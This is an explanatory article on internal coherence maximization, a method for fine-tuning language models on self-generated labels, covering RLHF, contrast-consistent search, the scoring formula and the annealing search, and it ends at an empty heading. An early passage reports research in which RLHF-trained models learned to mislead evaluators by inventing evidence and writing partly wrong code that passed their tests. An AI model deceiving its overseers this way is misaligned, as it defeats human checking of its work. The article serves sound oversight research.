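# Unsupervised elicitation by internal coherence maximization

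## Training a model when nobody can supply reliable labels

Internal coherence maximization (ICM) is a method for fine-tuning a language model on labels that no person supplied. It starts with a pretrained model, which has been trained only to predict text, and a set of unlabelled questions. A search procedure looks for labels that the model can predict from one another and that break no simple logical rule, and the developer then trains the model on those labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues introduced the method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* in June 2025 and revised the paper in January 2026; most of the team worked at Anthropic. ICM belongs to a small field called unsupervised elicitation, which aims to get accurate answers from a model without showing it any correct ones. The field exists because human judgment, the usual source of correct answers, becomes less reliable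 as the work gets harder.

### How developers normally steer a model

A pretrained language model takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. That training does not make the model useful to someone with a question, since a question on the web may well be followed by another question. Developers make the model useful through further training, called post-training. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the standard recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, where they turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

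The team hired 40 contractors. For about 13,000 prompts, it collected demonstrations (answers showing the behaviour the contractors wanted) and trained the model to imitate them. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked several model outputs from best to worst. The team used these preference labels to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a high score if a contractor would probably have approved. In the final step, reinforcement learning, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the training algorithm adjusted the language model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The contractors preferred the outputs of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters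 to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations and reinforcement learning from human feedback both depend on people who can tell a good answer from a bad one. When people can't, the model learns the mistakes in their demonstrations, and the reward model learns the raters' systematic errors, which reinforcement learning can then exploit.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the damage from training on flawed human feedback. They gave paid evaluators three minutes to judge a model's answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, or ten minutes to judge a program, and compared the verdicts with correct labels before and after RLHF. Approval rose by 14.3 percentage points for programs, and by 6.0 points for the reading task when the reward model imitated human judges of the same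 task, but correctness barely changed. The share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on the reading task and by 18.3 points on programs. The models had learned to invent or cherry-pick supporting evidence, and to write partly wrong programs that passed every test the evaluators designed.

Those models were small (7 billion parameters), and experts with more time would presumably have caught more, so the percentages may not carry over to other settings. But the time limit stands in for a problem that more time may not solve. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) give the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, where nobody could reliably judge whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading systems already match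 or exceed experts on standardised tests in a range of professional and scientific subjects, though they still fail at some basic tasks.

For some tasks, a program can judge the output by comparing a final number with the known answer or by running a test suite, but most tasks have no such check. Unsupervised elicitation gets the labels from the pretrained model itself, which requires a way to get judgments from a system that only predicts text.

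### Reading a verdict from next-token probabilities

To have a model check arithmetic, one can write "Claim: 17 × 3 = 51. I think this claim is" and look at the probabilities of the next token. If the model gives 0.45 to "True" and 0.15 to "False", with the rest spread over other words, the verdict is True. Wen and colleagues put all their benchmark tasks in this form. For comparisons, the claim is that response A is more helpful and harmless than response B. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) also keep the strength of the verdict as a truth score, which is the log probability of the positive token minus that of the negative one. In the example, the score is log(0.45/0.15) = log 3, or about 1.1.

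The prompt above is zero-shot because it contains no solved examples. A few-shot prompt puts solved examples before the claim about 17 × 3: "Claim: 12 + 9 = 21. I think this claim is True. Claim: 8 × 7 = 54. I think this claim is False." These show the model what kind of verdict belongs in the blank. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on GPT-3, used "few-shot" to mean as many examples as would fit in the context window (the text a model can take in at once), typically 10 to 100. Context windows have since grown, and many-shot prompting, which *AdapShot* (2026) reviews, can use hundreds of examples. Wen and colleagues fitted 160 into the prompt for one of their tasks. The examples don't change the model's weights, so they affect its answers only while they stay in the prompt.

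Researchers usually work with the logarithm of a probability. The natural log of 1 is 0, and lower probabilities have negative logs: about −0.11 for 0.9, −0.69 for 0.5, and −4.6 for 0.01. Adding logs is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so a sum of log probabilities can score a whole list of labels. A single label to which the model gives a very low probability can lower that sum a lot. Two labels at 0.9 and one at 0.01 total about −4.8, which is worse than the −2.1 for three labels at 0.5.

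Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. If the claim about 17 × 3 is labeled "True" and the model gives that token a probability of 0.45, a training step adjusts the weights to raise that probability. Training repeats this across the whole dataset. Afterwards, the prompt needs no examples. For TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, Wen and colleagues fine-tuned with three passes over training data drawn from a set of 2,560 claims.

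Golden labels are the benchmark's own, which experimenters treat as correct and use as the ceiling for comparison. Human labels come from particular annotators and may be wrong. If a worked solution reaches the correct answer, 51, through two errors that cancel, a golden label that takes the steps into account is False, but a hurried annotator may mark the solution True. The distinction is less clear for helpfulness, where both kinds of label can be human opinion and the golden ones are only less noisy. On Alpaca, a dataset of paired assistant responses, Wen and colleagues used the majority vote of four people as the golden test label and the single annotation that came with each training example as the human label.

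### Eliciting and teaching

The hypothesis behind elicitation is that a pretrained model already represents concepts such as correctness and helpfulness, because tracking them helps it predict what people write. If so, the model would need to learn little about these concepts in post-training, which would only have to get the model to use them.

Some early evidence comes from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They had pretrained models of up to 52 billion parameters propose answers to trivia questions, arithmetic, math word problems and programming tasks, then measured the probability the models assigned to an answer being true. Accuracy was higher on the questions where a sampled answer scored above 0.5 than on the full set, and this self-evaluation improved with model size. With few-shot prompts, the probabilities were also well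 calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers given a 70% probability of being true are true. Calibration was worse with zero-shot prompts, and the models tended to overestimate how plausible their own answers were. People can grade all of these tasks, so the result doesn't show whether the probabilities are also informative on tasks people can't grade.

Teaching, by contrast, adds something the weights lacked. A model needs teaching if it has to sort parcels by a firm's unpublished routing code, whereas it needs elicitation if it has absorbed plenty of arithmetic but scores badly because the prompt does not make clear that it should give a verdict. As Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, both models may start from the same zero-shot accuracy and improve with more data, so the two cases can look identical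 from the outside.

Their proposal is to count information instead. A label to which the model gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to transmit: one bit at 0.5, two at 0.25. Go through the $n$ training examples in order, and record the cost $c_i$ of each label just before the model trains on it. Then subtract what the finished model would pay on the same number of new examples, at an average of $\bar{c}$ bits per label. The difference is the excess description length, or EDL:

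$$\mathrm{EDL} = (c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n) - n\,\bar{c}$$

Suppose encoding 100 labels takes 60 bits over the course of training, and the finished model needs 0.2 bits per new label. The finished model would need only 20 bits for 100 labels, so training has put 40 bits of usable structure into the weights. Random yes/no labels take about one bit each both before and after training, so the difference is near zero. In practice, a latent skill may take very little data to bring out, while a missing one has to be learned label by label.

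This sets an upper limit on what ICM can do. People supply a task description and one or two logical rules but no outside labels, so ICM could not find the routing code however well its search ran. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unsupervised methods are limited by the capabilities a model already has.

### Contrast-consistent search

The main predecessor of ICM is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). CCS looks for truth in a model's internal activations and ignores its outputs. Instead of labels, it uses the rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, because few features other than truth obey such rules.

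For each yes-or-no question, CCS writes two texts, $x^+$ with the answer "Yes" and $x^-$ with the answer "No". The language model, whose weights stay fixed, processes both, and CCS records its activations, the numbers that one layer computes for the last token. CCS then subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise, the easiest thing to detect would be which word the text ends with. A small classifier called a linear probe then takes a weighted sum of the resulting activations and converts it to a number $p$ between 0 and 1, meant to be the probability that the text is true.

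Two loss terms train the probe. The consistency loss is small when the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[\,p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\,\right]^2$$

A probe that answers 0.5 to everything satisfies this perfectly and is useless. The confidence loss therefore asks that at least one of the two probabilities be close to zero:

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{\,p(x^+),\; p(x^-)\,\}^2$$

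CCS minimizes the sum of the consistency loss and the confidence loss, averaged over all pairs. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The confidence loss is also insufficient on its own, because a probe that called every text false would bring it to zero. The consistency loss for that probe would be 1. Neither loss determines which end of the scale means "true", because a probe with all its answers flipped can do equally well. The team checked both readings against the test labels and kept the better one.

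Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS reached 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for zero-shot prompting with balanced predictions and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. CCS therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between zero-shot prompting and the trained probe. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions in front of the prompt, the zero-shot accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but its activations still carried the right answers, and CCS accuracy held steady (82.1% before, 83.8% after).

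Schouten and Bloem (2025) complicated this explanation in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* by removing CCS's loss terms one at a time. Although consistency was the motivating idea, removing the consistency term lowered accuracy on film reviews only from 87% to 81%, while removing the confidence term lowered it to 60%. They found that the confidence term pulls the probe toward the directions in which activations vary most, and so toward the most prominent feature. This works when that feature is truth, but critics had already shown in 2023 that it need not be. Results also depended on the probe's random starting point, with a standard deviation of 14 points on one dataset. CCS falls well short of ICM on the benchmarks in the ICM paper.

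### ICM and its neighbours

Weak-to-strong generalization trains a model on labels from a weaker supervisor. Burns and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model, and on language tasks it typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two. ICM can be seen as the limiting case, in which the weak supervisor is removed.

Other methods from 2025 reward a model for its own confidence. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model this way on math problems without answers. It scored 61.2% on a standard test, compared with 63.6% when trained with the answers. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found that such rewards reinforce whatever the model already favours, so performance rises and later collapses. They also found that these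 methods fail badly when the model's confidence doesn't match its correctness.

Like CCS, ICM assumes that correct labels should cohere, but it uses the model's output probabilities and requires a much richer coherence than agreement between a statement and its negation. Its score rewards mutual predictability, meaning that the model should assign each label a high probability when all the other labelled examples are in its prompt. Labelling every example "True" would also make the labels easy to predict, so a second term penalizes logical contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same question "True". The search starts with a handful of random labels, then adds or revises one at a time, mostly keeping changes that raise the score. The final labels are then used for fine-tuning, as human labels would be. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, the blog post that accompanied the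 paper, Wen, Ankner and colleagues stress that people still have to describe the task, and that the method cannot elicit a preference the model has no basis for predicting, such as a taste for poems about the sun.

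## How a set of labels is scored

ICM chooses between labellings of the same questions without knowing the answers, so it needs a score that tends to be higher for the better labelling. Wen and colleagues' score, $U$, combines mutual predictability with a penalty for contradictions. It applies to the whole set, so whether a particular label raises or lowers $U$ depends on the other labels.

### Mutual predictability

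Call the labelled dataset $D$. It holds $N$ examples, each with an input $x_i$ and a label $y_i$. The input is the full text of a claim up to "I think this claim is", and the label is True or False. The mutual predictability of $D$ is

$$\mathcal{P}(D) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the pretrained model, $P_\theta$ for the probability it assigns, and $D \setminus (x_i, y_i)$ for the dataset with example $i$ taken out. (In the paper the sum starts at $i = 0$, which would give one term too many.)

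To compute one term, the method prompts the model with the other $N-1$ claims and their current labels, followed by claim $i$, and takes the log probability of $y_i$. It repeats this for every claim, so scoring 100 labels once takes 100 prompts, each with 99 labeled examples. The highest possible total is 0, which would require the model to be certain of every label. If the labels came from coin flips and the model gave each one a probability of 0.5, the total for 100 examples would be about −69.

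This is close to leave-one-out cross-validation, in which a statistician hides one data point, fits a model to the rest and checks how well it predicts the hidden one. The statistician normally uses this to compare models on fixed labels, whereas ICM keeps the model fixed and varies the labels. A commenter on the blog post by Wen and colleagues tried the same idea with linear probes, searching for the logically consistent labels with the best cross-validation result, and reported closing about 100% of the gap to supervised training. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, later found that CCS does about as well as this kind of probe. They weren't very surprised, since both methods favour probes that separate True examples from False ones by a wide margin.

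A wrong label can lower $\mathcal{P}(D)$ in two ways. The model may give the label itself a low probability, and the label is also in the prompt for each of the other $N-1$ labels, where it can make them harder to predict. Labels therefore score highest when they all follow from one concept that the model can learn from the examples. People hint to the model which concept they want through the wording of the claim ("more helpful and harmless"), which is part of every $x_i$. Another commenter, who was replicating the work, thought these words contributed a lot to the results, but gave no figures.

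The labels that are easiest to predict may carry no information. A pretrained model is very good at continuing patterns. If 99 claims in a row end in "True", it will probably give a high probability to "True" for the hundredth, more or less regardless of the content. Correct labels follow no simple pattern, and some depend on questions where the model's predictions are uncertain. Labelling every claim "True", or every claim "False", can therefore get a higher $\mathcal{P}(D)$ than the correct labelling. Wen and colleagues call such solutions degenerate, and they add a second term based on logic to prevent them. Without this term, the search almost always ended in a degenerate labelling on Alpaca.

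### Logical consistency

The inconsistency count is

$$\mathcal{I}(D) = \sum_{1 \le i,\,j \le N} c\big((x_i, y_i),\,(x_j, y_j)\big)$$

The function $c$ takes two examples with their labels and returns 0 or 1. The scoring formula only makes sense if 1 means that the labels contradict each other, because $\mathcal{I}(D)$ counts the pairs for which $c = 1$ and $U$ subtracts that count. Wen and colleagues write that $c$ checks whether the two labels are consistent, which suggests the opposite, but then every agreement would lower the score. Their search algorithm also fits the contradiction reading, since it looks for a contradictory pair to repair whenever $\mathcal{I}(D)$ is not zero. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, likewise describe the term as a penalty on contradictory labels. However, in Wen and colleagues' version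 of ICM for large datasets, 1 has to mean "consistent", because that version chooses labels that maximize $c$.

Both $i$ and $j$ run over the whole dataset, so each contradictory pair enters the sum twice, once in each order.

Someone has to write $c$ for each task. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the team sampled several solutions to each problem from language models. Two solutions to the same problem cannot both be True if their final answers differ. Alpaca includes each comparison in both directions, and "A is more helpful and harmless than B" and "B is more helpful and harmless than A" cannot both be True. The same rule applies to the author-gender task, in which the model judges which of two blog posts a man wrote. TruthfulQA also has several answers per question, but according to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule for that task relied on the benchmark's true labels.

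Read literally, the rules for math problems and comparisons forbid only two Trues. They allow two Falses, so labelling everything False gives an inconsistency count of zero. Requiring exactly one True fixes this for comparisons. Shrivastava and colleagues did this in their experiments, giving True to whichever direction had the higher truth score and False to its reverse. Math problems are harder to fix because every sampled solution to a problem may be wrong, in which case requiring one True would force an error.

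For GSM8K, Shrivastava and colleagues also require solutions with the same final answer to share a label. This rule is sensible but not logically necessary, because the golden labels also depend on the intermediate steps, so two solutions with the same final answer can deserve different labels.

The function $c$ compares only two examples at a time, so it cannot detect a contradiction that appears only when three are taken together. For example, the labels might imply that A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A, even though no two of them contradict each other. Wen and colleagues suspect that mutual predictability catches many of the subtler inconsistencies that simple rules miss, and they argue that simple rules are enough in practice.

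Some questions don't suit such rules. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) used ICM to infer how people in different countries answer survey questions. They kept only questions with two or three answer options. They dropped those with five-point scales because merging neighbouring options skewed the data, and so did treating all five as separate.

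### The combined score on four statements

The full score is

$$U(D) = \alpha \cdot \mathcal{P}(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number, chosen by the experimenter, that sets how much predictability counts relative to consistency. Both terms can only pull the score down, so $U$ is never above 0. It also tends to fall as the dataset grows, since every new label adds another log probability. A new label predicted at 0.90 costs about 5 points at $\alpha = 50$, unless it makes the other labels easier to predict. Scores are therefore easiest to interpret when they belong to rival labellings of the same examples.

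Wen and colleagues illustrate the idea with four statements about lying, honesty, hacking tests and writing correct code. The table adapts them into two comparisons and their reverses. Each probability is an invented example of what a model might assign to the label shown when its prompt contains the other three labelled statements.

| Statement | Good labelling | Flipped | All True |
|---|---|---|---|
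| Honesty is better than lying | True (0.90) | False (0.70) | True (0.95) |
| Lying is better than honesty | False (0.90) | True (0.70) | True (0.95) |
| Writing correct code is better than hacking the tests | True (0.90) | False (0.70) | True (0.95) |
| Hacking the tests is better than writing correct code | False (0.90) | True (0.70) | True (0.95) |
| $\mathcal{P}(D)$ | −0.42 | −1.43 | −0.21 |
| $\mathcal{I}(D)$ | 0 | 0 | 4 |
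| $U(D)$ at $\alpha = 50$ | −21.1 | −71.3 | −14.3 |

For the good labelling, adding the natural log of 0.90 (−0.105) four times gives −0.421, and multiplying by 50 gives −21.1. The all-True labelling contains two contradictions, one on honesty and one on code. Each counts twice, so $\mathcal{I}(D)$ is 4.

The good labelling and the flipped one are both perfectly consistent, so their scores differ only in predictability. The table assumes that the model is unlikely to call honesty worse than lying, even after three flipped examples, because it was trained on a lot of text in which people prefer honesty. If the flipped examples led it to predict those labels at 0.90 too, the two labellings would tie.

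A labelling that favours honesty but also favours hacking the tests is just as consistent. But no obvious single concept fits it, so the model might give each label a probability of only 0.5. The score would then be about −139, far below that of the flipped labelling. Mutual predictability is useful because it can rule out this kind of mixture, which no logical rule would exclude.

With these numbers, the all-True labelling wins even though half of its labels are wrong, because its small advantage in predictability outweighs its two contradictions. This result depends on the invented probabilities. At 0.90 per label, the all-True labelling would score −25.1 and lose to the good labelling.

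### How little a contradiction costs

One contradictory pair lowers $U$ by 2. At $\alpha = 50$, a gain of 0.04 nats (the unit of natural log probability) in $\mathcal{P}(D)$ offsets this. Raising the probability of a single label from 0.90 to 0.937 produces that gain.

In a dataset of 100 examples that form 50 reversed pairs, labelling every example "True" breaks the rule in every pair and lowers the score by 100 points. This is equivalent to 2 nats over the whole dataset, or 0.02 nats per example. If the model gives each label in a correct, consistent labelling a probability of 0.90, the all-True labelling scores higher once the model gives each of its labels a probability above 0.918.

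Wen and colleagues always started with $\alpha = 50$ and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30. A large $\alpha$ usually gave better labels, they report, but it could also make the search reject too many new ones. They adjusted it by watching the speed of the search on the training data, without consulting any validation labels. Lowering $\alpha$ makes contradictions more expensive, but not by much:

| $\alpha$ | Cost of one contradictory pair | Cost per example of labelling all reversed pairs True | Probability per label above which all-True beats a consistent labelling at 0.90 |
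|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.04 nats | 0.02 nats | 0.918 |
| 30 | 0.067 nats | 0.033 nats | 0.931 |
| 20 | 0.10 nats | 0.05 nats | 0.946 |

Only with $\alpha$ below about 9.5 would the consistent labelling be safe, because all-True would then need probabilities above 1.

Adding more reversed pairs doesn't change this balance, because predictability and the inconsistency count grow in the same proportion, but larger groups of competing answers increase the penalty per example. If a math problem has $k$ solutions with $k$ different final answers, labeling them all True creates $k(k-1)/2$ contradictory pairs, or $k-1$ points per solution. With eight solutions, the penalty at $\alpha = 50$ is 0.14 nats per example, seven times the penalty for reversed pairs. The penalty is therefore weakest on comparison tasks such as Alpaca.

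This arithmetic helps explain why Wen and colleagues found that maximizing $U$ alone during the search still left substantial inconsistencies among the labels. They added a routine that repairs contradictions directly.

The software may not follow the published formula. Mahbub and colleagues also set $\alpha$ to 50, but they report coherence scores between about 99 and 150, although $U$ as published can't be positive. Presumably they scaled or defined the score differently. Such differences could matter a lot. For instance, if a program averaged the log probabilities over the examples instead of adding them, each contradiction would weigh $N$ times as much relative to predictability, and the penalty would no longer be weak.

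### What the score does not contain

$U$ does not directly measure whether labels are correct. Correct labels can score well because the model has learned a concept of correctness and can easily predict labels that follow it. But labels that follow some other concept can score well for the same reason. Suppose every Alpaca comparison were labelled in favour of the longer response. No comparison would be labelled True in both directions, and the model could probably learn the pattern from the examples. Shrivastava and colleagues raise a more worrying case, in which the consistent and prominent concept is a mistaken human belief.

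Consistency alone does not guarantee accuracy. In the author-gender experiment, Wen and colleagues report that the labels from five human annotators were perfectly consistent, but on the 48 training examples they were only 53.8% accurate, barely better than guessing.

A high overall score doesn't guarantee accurate labels either. Mahbub and colleagues fixed a few labels to the true survey answers, let ICM infer the rest, and compared ways of choosing which questions to fix. For Britain, more coherent label sets were also more accurate. For Indonesia, the most coherent set (scoring 150.0) had 75% of its labels right, while the least coherent (138.2) had 81%. In the three countries they tested, fixing a few labels led to lower coherence but higher accuracy on new questions than using ICM alone.

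The score also has no term for how plausible a labelling is as a whole. Suppose a dataset contains "Honesty is better than lying" and the near copy "It is better to be honest than to lie", both labelled False. Each makes the other easier to predict, so both labels may get a fairly high log probability. With no examples in the prompt, the model might give either label a very low probability, but $\mathcal{P}(D)$ never includes that probability because the model predicts each label with all the others in the prompt. The joint probability of the labels would include it. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) likens mutual predictability to pseudo-likelihood, which statisticians use in place of the joint probability because it is easier to compute.

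## How the search builds the label set

The score $U$ ranks labellings but does not produce them. If every example can be True or False, $N$ examples have $2^N$ possible labellings. Four statements have only 16, so a program could score them all. But 128 examples have about $3 \times 10^{38}$, and for the 2,560 training claims from TruthfulQA the number has 771 digits. Logical rules reduce the number but can still leave too many to score. If 100 examples form 50 reversed pairs and each pair must contain exactly one True, about a quadrillion labellings remain, and each takes 100 prompts to score.

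A program can't choose each label separately, because changing one label changes the prompt for all the others. Wen and colleagues describe the task as an integer programming problem (a search for the best combination of whole-number values). They consider it infeasible to solve exactly for datasets of more than about a thousand examples, so their algorithm searches for a good labelling rather than the best one.

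### Simulated annealing

The simplest approximate search is hill climbing, which makes a small change and keeps it only if the score rises, so it can get stuck. In the example with four statements about honesty and code, correcting only the honesty pair of the flipped labelling lowers the score from −71.3 to about −139, so hill climbing that corrects one pair at a time would keep the flipped labelling.

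Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a change that lowers the score, and a temperature $T$ controls how often. If a change alters the score by a negative amount $\Delta$, the search accepts it with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$. It accepts a loss of 5 points 61% of the time at a temperature of 10, but less than 1% of the time at a temperature of 1. The temperature starts high so that the search can explore, then falls to make the search more selective.

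At iteration $n$, Wen and colleagues set the temperature to

$$T = \max\left(T_{\min},\; \frac{T_0}{1 + \beta \log n}\right)$$

with an initial temperature $T_0 = 10$, a final temperature $T_{\min} = 0.01$ and a cooling rate $\beta = 0.99$. With natural logarithms, the temperature is 10 at the first iteration, 3.0 at the tenth, 1.8 at the hundredth and 1.3 at the thousandth. Most of the cooling therefore happens within the first few dozen iterations. After that the temperature hardly moves, and it would take about $10^{438}$ iterations to reach 0.01. In practice the final temperature plays no role.

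These temperatures are low compared with some of the drops in $U$. That first correction lowers $U$ by 67 points, so it has about a 0.1% chance of being accepted at the first iteration and almost none at the hundredth. Annealing alone would therefore rarely get a search out of a coherent but wrong labelling. Wen and colleagues rely more on starting with few labels and on a routine that repairs contradictions.

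### One iteration

Before the main loop begins, the algorithm picks $K$ examples (usually 8), labels them at random and repairs any contradictions among them. Each iteration then goes as follows:

1. Lower the temperature according to the schedule.
2. Draw an example from the whole dataset, whether or not it already has a label.
3. Prompt the model with all the other labelled examples, and give the drawn example the label with the higher probability. Any earlier label it had stays out of the prompt, and the new one replaces it.
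4. Repair contradictions in the resulting label set.
5. Compute $U$ for the repaired set and subtract $U$ for the set as it stood before the iteration. If the difference $\Delta$ is positive, keep the new set. Otherwise keep it with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$, or else go back to the old one.

The search can draw examples that already have labels, which lets it correct earlier mistakes. A label chosen when the prompt held eight random examples may look wrong once the prompt holds a hundred better ones.

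The search is more likely to draw an unlabelled example if a logical rule ties it to a labelled one. Wen and colleagues suggest giving such an example 100 times the weight of the others. If a dataset of 100 examples contains one such example, it has a weight of 100 and the other 99 have a weight of 1 each, so the search draws it about half the time. Once "A is better than B" has a label, the search will usually label "B is better than A" soon after, while the rule can still expose a mistake.

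In step 3, ICM always proposes the model's best guess, whereas textbook simulated annealing proposes random changes. This saves a lot of time on proposals that have little chance of being accepted, but it also narrows the search. The best guess is the most probable label for the drawn example, and its effect on the other labels counts only in step 5, when the search computes the full score. A less probable label that would make many others easier to predict can enter only through a repair. Drawing an example that already has the label the model currently favours changes nothing, unless the repair step finds an old contradiction to fix.

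### Repairing contradictions

The repair routine, which Wen and colleagues call ConsistencyFix, picks a pair of examples whose labels contradict each other. It computes $U$ for each combination of labels that the logical rule allows for this pair and keeps the combination with the highest $U$. For a comparison and its reverse, which cannot both be True, the rule allows three combinations: True and False, False and True, and False and False. The routine repeats this until no contradictions remain, up to $M$ times. Wen and colleagues give no value for $M$ in their list of settings.

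In the published pseudocode, the routine keeps a repair only if it raises $U$. This is puzzling because the routine is meant to remove contradictions that maximizing $U$ leaves in place, and this rule rejects any repair that lowers $U$. At $\alpha = 50$, a contradiction would survive whenever every way of resolving it reduced predictability by more than 0.04 nats.

Even under this condition, the routine is useful because it can change two labels at once. The main loop may never find such a change because it proposes one label at a time. But in the text, Wen and colleagues omit the condition and say the algorithm selects the best consistent combination. If their software works that way, repairs are much stricter and could eliminate contradictions that the weak penalty would leave in place.

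It also matters that the search repairs inconsistencies before it computes the score. Suppose the existing labels are wrong but consistent with one another, and the search proposes a correct label that contradicts them. If it scored the new label immediately, that label would look like the mistake, and the search would probably reject it. Because the repair comes first, the search also tries changing the old label, and can then score the new one as part of a corrected set. The repair can also change the new label instead if that gives a higher $U$.

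### Five iterations on six statements

A small example with invented probabilities shows how these steps work together. The dataset contains the two statements about honesty, the two about code, and a new pair: "A rhymed answer is better than a plain one" and its reverse. The search runs at $\alpha = 50$ and starts with one random label instead of eight.

The search starts by randomly labeling "Lying is better than honesty" as True. Without any examples, the model gives this label a probability of 0.30, so $U$ is 50 × log 0.30, or −60.2.

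| Iteration | $T$ | Statement drawn | Proposed label | $U$ before | $U$ after | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | Honesty is better than lying | True (0.60) | −60.2 | −22.3 | Accepted, with a repair |
| 2 | 5.9 | Writing correct code is better than hacking the tests | True (0.85) | −22.3 | −24.4 | Accepted (71% chance) |
| 3 | 4.8 | Hacking the tests is better than writing correct code | False (0.90) | −24.4 | −21.1 | Accepted |
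| 4 | 4.2 | Honesty is better than lying | True (0.90) | −21.1 | −21.1 | No change |
| 5 | 3.9 | A rhymed answer is better than a plain one | True (0.55) | −21.1 | −51.0 | Rejected (0.04% chance of acceptance) |

In iteration 1, the search is very likely to draw the honesty statement, because it is unlabelled and tied to the one labelled example. The model leans towards True despite the misleading example in its prompt. Both statements in the pair are now labelled True, which is a contradiction, so the repair routine compares the three consistent combinations. Calling lying better gives each label a probability of 0.40, for a total score of −91.6. Labelling both statements False scores −106.0. Calling honesty better gives each label a probability of 0.80, for a total score of −22.3, so the routine chooses this combination and reverses the random starting label.

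Without the repair, the two True labels would have scored −108.0. That is 47.8 points below the starting score, and the search would have had less than a 1% chance of accepting the correct label.

The label in iteration 2 lowers the score by 8.1 points by itself, but it also raises the probability of each honesty label from 0.80 to 0.85, which adds 6.1 points. The search usually accepts a net loss this small at this temperature. In iteration 3, the new label lowers the score by 5.3 points but adds 8.6, because all three existing labels become easier to predict. In iteration 4, the search redraws a labelled statement and assigns it the same label again.

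The rhymed answer is different because the model can't predict its label with much confidence, and labelling it gives the model no information about honesty or code. Adding the label would therefore lose the full 29.9 points, so the search rejects it. The temperature would be lower on later draws, so this pair would probably stay unlabelled unless other labels made its label easier to predict.

### How confident a new label has to be

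An empty label set has the highest possible score, 0, so an algorithm that maximized the published formula and could delete examples would score best by labelling nothing. ICM avoids this because its main loop never removes an example. But adding an example still lowers the score at first, and unless the other labels' contribution to the score rises enough to offset the drop, the addition has to pass the temperature test.

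The following table gives the chance that the search accepts a new label at $\alpha = 50$ if the label does not change the probabilities of the other labels.

| Probability of the new label | Change in $U$ | Iteration 1 | Iteration 100 | Iteration 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.5 | 95% | 76% | 67% |
| 0.90 | −5.3 | 59% | 5% | 2% |
| 0.60 | −25.5 | 8% | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |

The rule strongly favours labels that the model predicts with confidence. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues suspected that this is part of why ICM works, because the search would label the easy examples early and the model would then have more accurate examples in its prompt when it labelled the hard ones.

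The search can still accept a less certain label if it helps the model predict the others, and the help can be tiny when it spreads over many labels. Once there are 100 labelled examples, a new label with a probability of 0.90 makes up for its own uncertainty if it raises the probability of each of the others from 0.900 to about 0.901. A label that clarifies the concept could easily do this. A label that confuses the model lowers the other probabilities, which makes the search even more likely to reject it.

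Lowering $\alpha$ speeds up the search by letting in more doubtful labels, which is why Wen and colleagues lowered it when the search ran slowly. At $\alpha = 20$, a label with a probability of 0.90 lowers the score by only 2.1 points, and its chance of acceptance at iteration 100 rises from 5% to 31%. For predictability, lowering $\alpha$ is equivalent to raising the temperature.

All of this assumes that the software adds up the log probabilities, as the published formula does. If it averaged them, the acceptance rule would hardly filter anything. For example, adding a label with a probability of 0.60 to 100 labels with a probability of 0.90 each lowers $U$ by 25.5 points with a sum, but by only about 0.2 points with an average. At a temperature of 1.8, the search would accept that 0.2-point drop 89% of the time.

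The available evidence does not settle whether the experiments used a sum or an average. Wen and colleagues report that the search needed only 2.0 to 3.9 iterations per example, whereas a 5% acceptance rate would require about 20. But the search could also be that fast with a sum, if most labels were nearly certain or made the others more predictable. Mahbub and colleagues report positive coherence scores, which fit neither a sum nor an average. They would fit an average margin, where the margin is the log probability of the chosen label minus that of its rival. At $\alpha = 50$, a typical margin of 2 to 3 nats (a probability of roughly 0.88 to 0.95) would give scores of 100 to 150, close to the reported range. That may be a coincidence, but if it isn't, the acceptance rule in those experiments was far more lenient than the formula implies.

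### The starting labels

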